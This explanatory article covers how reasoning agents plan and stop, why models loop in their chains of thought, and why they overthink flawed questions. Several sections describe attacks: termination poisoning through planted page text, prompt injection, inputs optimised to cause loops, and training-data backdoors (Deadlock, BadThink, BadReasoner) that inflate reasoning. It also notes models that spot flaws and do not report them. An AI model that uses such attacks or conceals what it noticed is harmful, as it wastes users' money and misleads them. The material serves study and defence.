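# Planning Stalls, Infinite Loops and Chain-of-Thought Manipulation in Reasoning Agents

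## How a reasoning agent plans, acts and decides to stop

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate working in ordinary language) before its answer. An agent consists of a language model, nowadays often a reasoning model, and a program called the harness, which runs the model repeatedly with tools such as a search engine, a file editor or a command line. The harness runs each tool call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses what to do next. The harness also keeps the history and enforces any limits that the operator has set.

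Agents now research questions and repair software with little supervision, and in most designs the model also decides when the work is done. An agent may keep working without making progress, which costs money because providers charge by the token, or it may work towards something its user never asked for. Both failures happen by accident, but someone who controls part of what the agent reads can also cause them deliberately.

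### The cycle, in a six-step search

The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, in which a model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. To answer questions from Wikipedia, the model could search for a page and receive its first five sentences, look up a word on that page and receive the next sentence containing it, or finish with an answer.

Suppose a user asks such an agent in what year the architect of a certain town hall died. A clean run might take six steps:

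1. The agent searches for the town hall. The opening sentences give its location and style but no architect.
2. It looks up "architect" on the same page and finds a surname with initials.
3. It searches for that name. No page has exactly that title, so the tool suggests five similar ones.
4. It picks the likeliest of the five and searches again. The page describes the right person's buildings but its opening gives no dates.
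5. It looks up "died" and finds a sentence with the year.
6. It finishes with the year as its answer.

Before each action the model writes a thought, for instance that the opening sentences do not name the architect but the rest of the page might. In Yao and colleagues' formal description, the model at step $t$ has a context $c_t$, the record of all observations and actions so far, and chooses its next action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. A thought is also an action, but it has no effect on the outside world. It only lengthens the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where $\hat{a}_t$ is the thought. Every later choice therefore depends on the model's earlier thoughts as well as on what the tools returned, and a mistaken thought at step 2 is still in the context at step 5.

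Commercial agents keep this structure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation of an agent fixing failing tests. In the first turn, or pass through the cycle, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It reads the two relevant files in the second turn, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports success in plain text in the fourth. The context carries over from turn to turn. When it nears its maximum size, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

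Judging progress is the least visible part of the cycle. At step 4 of the town hall search, the model has to judge that it has found the right person but still lacks the date. *ReAct* has no separate component for this; the model writes the judgement in its chain of thought.

### Three ways to stop

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the stopping mechanisms of existing agents into three groups. In the first, the harness prompts the model to say whether the task is complete. In the second, the harness checks the output for a sign of completion, typically a final answer or a response with no further tool call. The third uses an outside check, such as a software test, a comparison with a known answer, or a person's approval. Xu and colleagues judge that the vast majority of production systems rely on the model's own assessment or on the absence of a tool call.

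The standard rule in developers' kits is to stop when the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's test-fixing agent stops this way, and OpenAI's guide for developers, *Running agents*, describes the same rule, in which the program keeps looping until the model gives a final answer with no more tool calls. This differs little from asking the model whether it is finished, because the model leaves out the tool call when it has concluded that it needs nothing more.

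The model bases that conclusion on its context, much of which was written by strangers. By the end of step 5, the town hall agent has read about a dozen sentences from an encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit. If they include a claim that the date of death is disputed, a seventh step is a sensible response, and the model has no independent way to tell whether the caveat is honest or planted. The same model reads the page and decides whether the search is over. Xu and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this weakness termination poisoning.

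A sound judgement does not always lead to a stop, either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) covers agents that kept querying a source after concluding in their own reasoning that its results were useless. Small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rarely stopped because of that judgement, even when shown a running count of useless results. A rule in the harness supplied the missing step by turning the count into an action. Language models labelled the agents' judgements, with the researchers settling disputed cases, and larger models may behave differently. Still, recognising that a line of search is useless and abandoning it are evidently separate abilities.

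An outside check avoids the problem only if it uses evidence from outside the conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can set a goal with a command, and a second model then decides after every turn whether the agent has met it. Anthropic notes that this second model runs no commands and opens no files, and judges only from the conversation. It may be less biased toward the first model's conclusions, but it reads the same text, including any planted sentences. Claude Code also lets users run a script after each turn, and a script that runs the tests checks the code directly.

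Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a strict version of this idea as a guard against stopping too early. An agent could declare completion only with a certificate that tied every claim in its answer to evidence in the record, and a deterministic program had to be able to rebuild each claimed value from that evidence. Agents under this rule stopped prematurely without support in 0 of 66 trials, compared with 40 of 66 under a controller that relied on a model's critique. They reached supported completions about as often (97 of 132 trials, compared with 92 of 132), so the strict rule did not visibly reduce useful work. The design suits questions such as what year someone died, where a program can find the value in the record, but it is less useful for requests such as improving an essay, where there is no value to rebuild.

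### Bounds

A bound is a limit that the model cannot override. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits as bounds. A bound ends the run whether or not the task is complete. In OpenAI's kit, for example, a run that exceeds its maximum number of turns raises an error.

Hou and colleagues distinguish between a loop that has an exit and one that has a bound, a difference that is easy to miss in code. One project they examined calls the model again for as long as the model keeps requesting a web search. That loop has an exit but no bound, because the model's output controls when it ends. The researchers confirmed 68 failures from missing or ineffective bounds across 47 projects. By the same standard, a user who writes "stop after 20 turns" into a Claude Code goal has not set a bound, because the evaluating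 model judges that clause from the conversation like any other. The separate turn limit in Anthropic's developer kit is a bound, because the harness counts the turns.

Anthropic's spending cap compares the cost with the limit only after a response arrives, so a run can exceed the limit by the cost of one response, plus whatever any subordinate agents spend before they stop. A limit can also be too low. A two-turn limit would have stopped the test-fixing agent before it edited anything. Yao and colleagues capped their agent at seven steps on one set of questions because further steps did not improve its results, and only 0.84% of its correct runs had needed all seven.

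### Four failures and one loose term

A model can repeat itself inside a single chain of thought. At step 3 it might write that the name is ambiguous, then keep repeating that sentence until it reaches its output limit, without issuing a search. The only unusual sign in a log of tool calls would be a very long wait.

Reflection that adds nothing is different, because the text stays relevant and usually ends. The model has the year, rechecks it, considers whether the sentence refers to a son of the same name, rechecks again, and gives the answer it had at the start. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, use "overthinking" only for such cases. They use "unbounded drift" for cases where the model can no longer stop normally, as in verbatim repetition, and accept that overthinking can turn into drift. The waste can be large even without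 an attacker. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, cite a benchmark on which reasoning models produced up to 70 times more tokens than necessary.

In the third failure, the agent repeats actions. It searches for the surname with initials, receives the same five suggestions, and searches for it again. Yao and colleagues described this as a frequent error pattern in 2022. They labelled a sample of failed runs by hand and classed 47% as reasoning errors, a category that includes failing to get out of repetitive steps, but they did not count repetition separately. Repeating an action is a fault when nothing has changed since the last attempt. The test-fixing agent was right to run the same command twice because it had edited the code in between.

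Derailment involves no repetition. For example, the agent might pick the wrong name from the five suggestions, a painter, and then efficiently find the year the painter died. Every action is new and the run ends on time, so a repeat counter would not catch the mistake. Useless search results are one cause of derailment. Yao and colleagues attributed 23% of the failures in their sample to them, and observed that the model then struggled to recover its line of reasoning.

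People who work on agents have no agreed definition of a planning stall. In *Stuck in Place* (2026), where planners push a block in a simulator, an episode counts as stalled if the block moves less than 5 pixels and turns less than 5 degrees over a set number of planning steps. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026), also on simulated control, flags a stall when none of five successive value estimates reaches 1.27 times the starting one. For language models, the benchmark *AdaPlanBench* (2026) ends a run after two turns in a row that uncover no new constraint and yield no valid plan. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a model to judge whether an agent is in a loop or has made no "meaningful progress for several steps". Claude Code halts a goal after several turns in a row without tool use.

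These rules give different results in real cases. An agent that sends the same search fifteen times is using its tools throughout, so Claude Code's rule would let it continue, while a rule that requires new information would stop it. A workable definition of a planning stall has to be broader and cover any stretch in which an agent keeps using steps or tokens without getting measurably closer to its goal. An agent that reads biographies of one wrong architect after another is stalled, even though it isn't in a loop.

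The word "measurably" matters in that definition because a system's own estimate of its progress can be wrong for a long time. During the stalls in *Stuck in Place*, the planner predicted an improvement from every batch of actions, while the actual improvement was zero. The planners in that paper are not language models, but the finding is a reason to measure stalls from the record of actions and their results.

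### Who can write where

Text reaches an agent from several people with different interests, and each of them can affect a different part of the cycle.

| Who writes | Where the text enters | What it can affect in the town hall search |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The request and any later messages | The question, and what counts as an answer |
| The author of a page or file | The observation, once the agent opens the page | The facts, and whether the search seems finished |
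| The tool provider | Descriptions of tools, and their results | Which action looks suitable, and whether the last one seems to have worked |
| The caller of the model's interface | The whole request, including the history | The record of earlier steps and, on some interfaces, the chain of thought |
| The supplier of training data | The model itself, before any task begins | How long it reasons, or what it concludes, on every question or only on some |

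Someone who writes a page has the least access and is the hardest to exclude, since an agent barred from reading strangers' pages cannot do much research. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read as it works. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the threat and demonstrated it on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attacker never talks to the agent and need not know who is using it. Tool providers have a similar opportunity, and Xu and colleagues point out that anyone can publish a plug-in whose text then enters the context of every user who loads it.

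Developers try to counter this by ranking instructions according to who wrote them. In its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) assigns different levels of authority to instructions from the company, developers and users. Under the first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model should treat tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text as untrusted data, and any instructions inside them as information rather than commands. But the model has to apply this ranking itself to a context in which all the text arrives together, and Xu and colleagues attribute prompt injection to language models' inability to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Ranking instructions also does little against a false statement of fact, which, like the sentence about a disputed date of death, gives no instruction.

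The interface's caller is whoever sends requests to the model by program, usually the harness developer. Some interfaces let the caller supply a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's output or chain of thought. The model continues this text as if it had written it. Yao and colleagues presented this kind of editing as an advantage because a person could correct an agent mid-run by changing its thoughts, but an attacker with the same access could make harmful changes.

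Training data is the most remote channel. Attacks that raise a neural network's energy use and delay go back to *Sponge Examples* (2020), in which an attacker optimises inputs for this purpose. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack into training. An attacker who controlled only a few of the training updates could poison a model so that it used more energy on every input.

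### Measuring the extra work

Step amplification is the number of steps an agent takes under attack divided by the number it takes on the same task without the attack. If the town hall search needs 6 steps normally and 21 after someone tampers with a page, the step amplification is 21/6 = 3.5×. A value of 1 means no effect, and a value below 1 means the agent stopped sooner than usual. Token amplification is the same ratio for tokens.

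An attack can increase the token count by a much larger factor than the step count, because the context grows with every step and the model reads all of it each time. If each step adds 500 tokens, the model reads 500 tokens at the first step, 1,000 at the second, and 500 × n(n+1)/2 in total over n steps. An attack that lengthens a run from 6 steps to 21 then raises the total from 10,500 tokens to 115,500, an 11× increase. Counting only the tokens that the model writes would give 3.5×, the same as the increase in steps, if each step were equally wordy. Providers also store repeated text and charge less for rereading it, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. A published figure for token amplification is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were counted.

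Neither ratio measures whether the answer was right, and both depend on the harness. For example, a limit of 12 steps caps step amplification on the town hall search at 2×, whatever the page contains, but a run that reaches the limit may leave the user with no answer.

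## Why a model repeats itself within one chain of thought

A model can get stuck in a loop within its chain of thought even without tools or an attacker. It chooses each token based on all the text so far, including its own, and in a loop that text makes another repetition the most likely continuation. The problem has usually been building for a while before the same sentence appears over and over in a log.

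### From impasse to lock-in

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. It starts with an impasse, where the model has found no solution but does not give up. Sentences beginning with "But", "Wait" or "Maybe" then accumulate. Models tend to write such words at points of high entropy, where the probability of the next token is spread over many candidates. Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$. Two candidates give 1 bit if they are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99%.

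Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping chains with 50 that did not loop. Just before the repetition began, the looping chains contained unusually many of these words. The model also gave these words an unusually large share of its attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.

The ideas begin to repeat before the words do. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations for every sentence and grouped sentences with similar activations into 200 clusters. Before a loop, the chain kept returning to the same few clusters even though the sentences still differed. One cluster contained proposals to think differently and to think about the equation differently, along with a suggestion that the model had misread the problem, each of which looks like a fresh start on its own.

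Verbatim repetition follows, and entropy drops abruptly to nearly zero. The activations for the same word in successive cycles become almost identical. A model normally attends mostly to the first and latest tokens in its context. In a loop, the latest tokens are all copies of one passage, so the model predicts the next token largely from those copies, and each new copy strengthens the prediction. Duan and colleagues consider a loop at this stage nearly inescapable. Since the activations shift before the wording repeats, a monitoring program could in principle catch the loop early.

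Loops of digits start without any expression of self-doubt. A long division or a square root can produce a run of zeros or a recurring decimal, and those digits soon fill the recent context and have the same effect.

The order of these events is better supported than the explanation through attention. Attention to recent copies would rise in any loop, whatever had started it, and Duan and colleagues examined the mechanism mainly in two models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) come closer to identifying a cause in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They trained small models on an artificial path-finding task and made one training example in a thousand an endless loop. As a loop continued, the probability that the resulting model would repeat it again rose towards 1, whereas it stayed roughly constant without those training examples. Models may therefore learn lock-in from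 a few very repetitive texts in their training data. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites earlier work that treats repetition as a fallback for a model with no plausible way to continue, which is consistent with loops starting at an impasse.

### How often models loop

Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate LoopBench, a set of 700 questions for measuring loops, with 100 for each of seven task types. Three types are long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method for approximating roots). The other four are recursive puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, circles of truth-tellers and liars, and logical paradoxes. The instructions require the model to write out every step. They define a numerical loop as a repeated run of digits more than 500 tokens long, and a statement loop as a group of sentences that recurs more than a set number of times.

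The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of the questions, with numerical loops on 17% and statement loops on 45%. With their reasoning modes switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%. Almost all of those loops were numerical, and each model had statement loops on about two questions in 700. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the researchers chose the sampling settings for the open models but used the providers' defaults for the commercial ones.

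Training for long reasoning seems to cause statement loops. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, produced none on LoopBench, while a reasoning model of the same size, built on the same Qwen generation, produced them on 37% of questions. Their rates of numerical loops were nearly the same, at 18% and 19%.

LoopBench is meant to provoke loops, and models loop on it far more often than on ordinary hard questions. The 7B model that looped on 62% of LoopBench did so on under 7% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics contest. Some of the published sample questions are also defective. One asks for the shortest path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9), where each move changes one coordinate by 1 and no point between the start and finish may have coordinates that add up to a multiple of 3. Every route has to pass through a point whose coordinates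 add up to 3, so no path exists. A model that keeps retrying is reacting to an ill-posed question, which is a separate cause of self-doubt.

Another sample question asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. The benchmark's rule would count that answer as a loop if the model writes one digit per token.

Neither Duan and colleagues nor Pipis and colleagues tested a model released in 2026, so their rates are for an earlier generation of models. *Know When to Stop* (2026) gives some idea of how harmful runaway reasoning is, though it measured length, not loops. On hard problems, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model either finished within 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or wrote 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% accuracy.

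### Low temperature and imperfect students

Most providers of open reasoning models advise users to run them at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ receives a new probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. A low temperature therefore favours the most probable token, and a temperature of zero, known as greedy decoding, always selects it.

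Pipis and colleagues sampled 20 chains for each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 at six temperatures between 0 and 1. They counted a chain as looping if any string of 30 consecutive text units appeared at least 20 times. A looser standard of 10 units appearing 10 times raised the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless reuse, for example of a formula.

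All the reasoning models in their study looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. LoopBench found mostly the same pattern. The 7B model's rate fell from 92% at a temperature of 0.1 to 19% at 1.0. In Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, however, numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%.

In distillation, developers train a smaller student model on text written by a larger teacher. At temperature zero, the teacher QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its chains, while its students OpenThinker3-7B and OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 10% and 30%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues point to errors in learning as a key cause. The smaller student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of chains on the hardest and 13% on the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models were again an exception and looped more on easier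 problems, because they often found the answer and then kept announcing that they were about to present it.

In one test, the researchers cut off the smaller student's chain just as its final loop was beginning and had both models continue from there. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. By GPT-5's grading, 34 of the teacher's continuations reached a key insight, compared with one of the student's. The text alone did not make the loop inevitable, at least that early in the loop, because a better-trained model could continue from the same words without looping.

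Their explanation for such cases starts from steps that are hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher restates a known fact with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the correct next step. Restating is easy to learn. The correct step depends on the context, and the student cannot tell it apart from $n-1$ other steps that are correct in other contexts. Training pushes the student to maximise

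$$p \log q_0 + \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i ,$$

where $q_0$ is its probability of restating and $q_i$ its probability of taking step $i$. The maximum lies at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the student restates with probability 0.3 and takes each of the five steps with probability 0.14. At temperature zero the teacher always takes the correct step, while the student always restates. Restating brings it back to the same decision, so it loops.

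Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small model trained on walks through a graph with a hub and five arms, only one of which led to the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. At temperature zero, the model tended to go back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in about 5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing an arm at random. When the arms were shorter, the correct choice at the hub was easier to learn and the looping almost disappeared.

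A higher temperature breaks up most loops without removing their cause. The student in the proof example restates about 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and only 30% at 1.0. But it still gives the correct step a probability of 0.14, where the teacher gives 0.7, so it usually takes other steps before it happens to choose the correct one. In a version of the graph task where the training walks also explored wrong arms, the model's walks at temperature 1 were on average 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. The OpenThinker students likewise wrote longer chains than their teacher at high temperatures, even after the loops had largely gone.

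Raising the temperature works better when the errors are small. Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on walks that chose among the five arms at random, so that no step was hard to learn. The model still developed slight preferences, which persisted from one visit to the hub to the next. At temperature zero it kept re-entering the same arms and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. At the higher temperatures it succeeded about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 its walks were no longer than the teacher's. Similarly, the smaller OpenThinker student made a mistake on a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

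These graph results are from models that Pipis and colleagues retrained after a reader found a programming error. The error did not affect the tests on real reasoning models. They acknowledge that the connection between the graph results and real chains of thought is still loose, since nobody can neatly list the possible "actions" in a proof written in prose.

### Does size help?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, but Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size or distillation. The underlying figures are easier to reconcile than these conclusions.

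| Family and type of loop | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, all loops, AIME at temperature 0 (Pipis and colleagues) | 76% (1.5B) | 49% (7B) | 37% (32B) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, all loops, LoopBench at 0.6 (Duan and colleagues) | 62% (7B) | 56% (14B) | 50% (32B) |
| Qwen3, statement loops, LoopBench at 0.6 (Duan and colleagues) | 10% (8B) | 5% (14B) | 4% (32B) |
| Qwen3, numerical loops, LoopBench at 0.6 (Duan and colleagues) | 19% (8B) | 22% (14B) | 26% (32B) |

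In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, looping rates on LoopBench fall as models get larger, at all three temperatures that Duan and colleagues tried. In the Qwen3 family, larger models produce fewer statement loops but more numerical loops, so the total hardly changes. AIME problems do not ask for hundreds of digits, so the AIME figures probably reflect mostly statement loops. It is unclear why numerical loops become more common in larger Qwen3 models. Larger models may follow the instruction to write out every digit more faithfully, which gives them more chances to run into a repeating decimal or to correctly produce 700 zeros.

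Differences between families are larger than most of these. Three reasoning models with 8 billion parameters looped on 41%, 29% and 15% of LoopBench, while Qwen3-32B looped on 31%. The model with the lowest rate, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a distilled student. A comparison across all families can therefore easily miss an effect of size, and a distilled student does not necessarily loop often.

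*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) supports the effect within a family, though it defines a loop differently, as a model resuming from a line of reasoning it has already rejected. With greedy decoding, 83% of the failed AIME 2025 chains from the 1.5B version of R1-Distill-Qwen looped, compared with 52% of those from the 7B version. This covers only two models, from the same family as before, but three separate tests of statement loops now point in the same direction.

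### Loops provoked on purpose

A model ends its output by producing a special end token, and many earlier attacks tried to make that token less likely. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this becomes harder as the output grows, because the number of possible continuations increases exponentially with length and one unexpected token can divert the text from the course the attacker prepared. Newer attacks try to create one of the conditions described above so that the model prolongs its own output.

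*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) targets the lock-in stage by optimising input text so that the model falls into low-entropy repetition. A third-party summary, Paper Notes' *LoopLLM*, reports outputs above 90% of the maximum length on 12 open models and two commercial ones. The text is also designed to transfer between models, so an attacker might prepare it on open models and use it against a service whose internals are hidden. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) combines repetition with suppression of the end token in models that describe images. Given altered images, a 3-billion-parameter model reached every output limit tested.

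Chatter Attack targets the self-doubt that comes earlier. Miao and colleagues optimise a prefix to the question so that the model opens its answer with a short expression of doubt and keeps attending to it as it reasons. The attack also raises entropy, which lock-in lowers, so the extra text should resemble prolonged hesitation more than verbatim copying. Responses reached up to 31.5 times their normal length when the attacker had full access to the model's parameters, and up to 18.5 times when the attacker could only send queries. Typical increases are smaller.

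The Deadlock Attack requires much more access. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. With this embedding in front of a question, the model became likely to write a word such as "Wait" after each finished sentence, and so never reached a conclusion. But users can type only ordinary tokens, and the attack failed whenever the researchers replaced the embedding with the nearest real ones. They therefore overwrote the embedding of a rare token, making that token a hidden trigger, or backdoor. An attacker would have to persuade someone to deploy the altered model and then send it the trigger.

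Under the attack, four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters reached the test's limit of 4,000 tokens on every question from three mathematics benchmarks. Without it, they averaged between 525 and 1,631 tokens, so the attack made outputs about 2.5 to 7.6 times as long, with the limit determining those ratios. The success rate was nearly the same when the limit was raised to 20,000 tokens. Instructions to be concise did not help. An operator would have trouble noticing the backdoor beforehand, because the rest of the model is unchanged and ordinary questions get ordinary answers.

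Other backdoors make the model reason for longer without necessarily trapping it. *BadThink* (2025) compares one such backdoor with a decoy problem placed in the prompt, using the same 14-billion-parameter model. With the backdoor, 94% of runs exceeded twice the normal median length, compared with 20% with the decoy. Nearly all chains with the decoy stayed under 3,000 tokens, while those with the backdoor often went well past 10,000.

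*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) plants its backdoor through training examples. Each poisoned example pairs a trigger with a correct chain of thought that another model has padded with redundant refinement steps, and examples that repeat the trigger more often have more padding. The attacker must get these examples into the victim's training data, but can then control the amount of extra reasoning by changing how often the trigger is repeated. Yi and colleagues report chains several times the normal length with no loss of correctness, so a user who checks only the answers would notice nothing wrong except the delay and a higher bill.

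## How false and missing premises prolong reasoning

A reasoning model given an unanswerable question is stuck from the start. Suppose a user writes that a bakery sells rolls in boxes of 12 at £9 a box and sold twice as many boxes on Saturday as on Friday, then asks how much money it took in on Saturday. The user has forgotten to give Friday's sales.

A reasoning model will typically write within a few sentences that it needs the number of boxes sold on Friday. It could stop there and request the figure. Instead it may treat the gap as a possible misreading and try 12 as Friday's figure, which gives 24 boxes and £216. But 12 is the number of rolls in a box, so the model drops that guess and tries to work out what the user probably meant. The user might want a formula, or the bakery might have sold a single box on Friday, which would make the answer £18. Nothing in the question confirms either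 guess, so the model rereads it, finds again that Friday's figure is missing, and tries another guess.

More reasoning can help on a hard but solvable problem because the answer follows from the information given. When a necessary number is missing, no amount of reasoning can produce it, and the model cannot check its guesses. The chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens without repeating itself verbatim and then end with one of those guesses.

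### Missing premises

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing-premise problem as a question that has exactly one valid answer until someone removes a premise. If the bakery sold 10 boxes on Friday, the only answer is £180. Without that figure, any multiple of £18 fits. The researchers built four sets of such questions:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as the value of ln(a + b), which a program generated by rule.
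- 300 elementary word problems from the benchmark SVAMP, in which the story of one problem precedes the question from another.
- 582 longer word problems from GSM8K, each with one number deleted at random. People then removed any that were still solvable.
- 58 competition problems from MATH 500, from which the researchers deleted a premise by hand.

Each defective question in the GSM8K set has an intact original, so the two can be compared directly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on the defective questions and 1,226 on the originals, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 1,516 and 384. Most of the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing. Models without training for long reasoning wrote slightly less on the defective questions than on the originals, and GPT-4o averaged 202 and 212 tokens.

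The extra reasoning rarely led to the right response, which was to point out the gap and either decline to answer or ask for the missing information. By GPT-4o's grading, DeepSeek-R1 did this on 16.5% of the defective GSM8K questions and o3-mini on 23.7%, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, an older reasoning model, did best at 55.7%. Fan and colleagues describe the non-reasoning models as quick to identify the defect, but those models still answered about half of these unanswerable questions. Their clearest advantage was using fewer tokens.

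DeepSeek-R1 usually noticed the gap, so failure to notice it does not explain the low rates. Fan and colleagues split each chain into steps at the blank lines and had GPT-4o look for the first step that questioned whether the problem was solvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of its chains on the GSM8K set. The doubt first appeared at about the second step on average, in chains that averaged 54 steps. On the formulas, the model expressed doubt every time but declined to answer only 6% of the time, failing to act on its own judgement like the search agents that kept querying useless sources.

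The remaining steps contain many words that signal hesitation. In DeepSeek-R1's chains, "but" appeared 7 times on an intact question and about 49 times on a defective one, while "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" together rose from about 4 to 45. Duan and colleagues found that such words also became more frequent just before loops.

Fan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the habit comes from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in the right format and does too little to limit length. They showed that it spreads easily through distillation. They trained the 7-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas. Afterward, it wrote longer answers to both intact and defective GSM8K questions, with a new gap in length between the two, and declined defective questions less often.

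### Contradictory premises

A question can also contain extra information that is contradictory or wrong. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCBench, a benchmark of 1,200 mathematics problems with four types of flaw. In the first type, one statement contradicts another, and in the second, a conclusion contradicts the statements it rests on. The third and fourth types include a worked solution with a mistake. In one of these, the model must continue the solution, and in the other it must look past the solution to answer a new question on the same topic.

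Each problem comes in an intact version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises. The cost ratio is the average number of output tokens on the flawed problems divided by the average on the intact ones, so it measures token amplification without an attacker. On the easiest third of the benchmark, o3-mini averaged 1,279 tokens on flawed problems and 328 on intact ones, a ratio of 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,590 and 956, a ratio of 2.71, and GPT-4o's ratio was 1.12.

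In one of its chains, DeepSeek-R1 spent tokens rechecking a contradiction that its final answer did not mention. The problem states that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which would be 91 yards, and also that she used 182 yards. The model rechecked the figures repeatedly and wrote that they contradicted each other. It then concluded that the quarter was probably a distraction and gave a total based on 182 yards. Li and colleagues suspect that o3-mini and its successor o4-mini also notice flaws without reporting them, because they reported only 14.4% and 4.0% of flaws unprompted but more than 70% when told to check.

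| Model | Flaws reported unprompted | Flaws reported when told to check | Cost ratio unprompted | Cost ratio when told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (no long reasoning) | 28.2% | 73.2% | 1.39 | 2.03 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 24.7% | 70.0% | 1.36 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 35.3% | 70.1% | 2.37 | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 2.71 | 1.06 |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 3.90 | 3.11 |

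The percentages cover the whole benchmark, while the cost ratios cover only its easiest third.

### When checking is worth the tokens

Some checking is warranted. If the bakery question had given Friday's takings as £90, the text still wouldn't state the number of boxes, but it would give enough information to work out the answer. A model that stopped whenever a quantity seemed to be missing would reject questions like that. Google's Gemma-2-27B, which has no long reasoning, illustrates the risk because it caught the most defects in Fan and colleagues' competition problems (38.5%) but also declined to answer 11.5% of the intact ones. GPT-4o caught 15.4% and wrongly declined 1.9%. The set is so small that the difference in wrong refusals is only about half a dozen questions.

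The Qwen3 models give the fairest test of whether long reasoning helps, since users can switch it on or off in the same model. At all three sizes Li and colleagues tested, switching it on raised the share of flaws the models reported unprompted by 6 to 11 percentage points. Reasoning models also did better than non-reasoning models on flaws inside a worked solution, which take some work to find. So long reasoning does not in itself make a model worse at questioning premises, although a quick reading of Fan and colleagues' results might suggest that it does. However, switching it on lengthened Qwen3-235B's average response to an easy flawed problem from 347 tokens to 3,629.

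Instructing Qwen3-235B to check the premises roughly doubled the share of flaws it reported with reasoning on, and halved the length of its responses to easy flawed problems. With the instruction, switching reasoning on or off made no difference to the share reported. DeepSeek-R1 reported more than three times as many flaws with the instruction as without it, and used hardly more tokens on flawed problems than on intact ones. This is probably because the instruction makes "this question is flawed" an acceptable answer, so the model no longer has to find an interpretation under which the question makes sense.

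Even with the instruction, o3-mini used about three times its normal number of tokens, and models without long reasoning wrote more than they did without it. Li and colleagues tested the instruction only on flawed problems, so they did not measure how often it would make a model find fault with a sound one.

Training might make the instruction unnecessary, but there is little evidence for this. Li and colleagues recommend adding flawed problems to training data and rewarding models for criticising them, but did not test the idea. Fan and colleagues' distillation experiment shows that 50 examples are enough to teach the bad habit, but does not show that a similar number of good examples would remove it.

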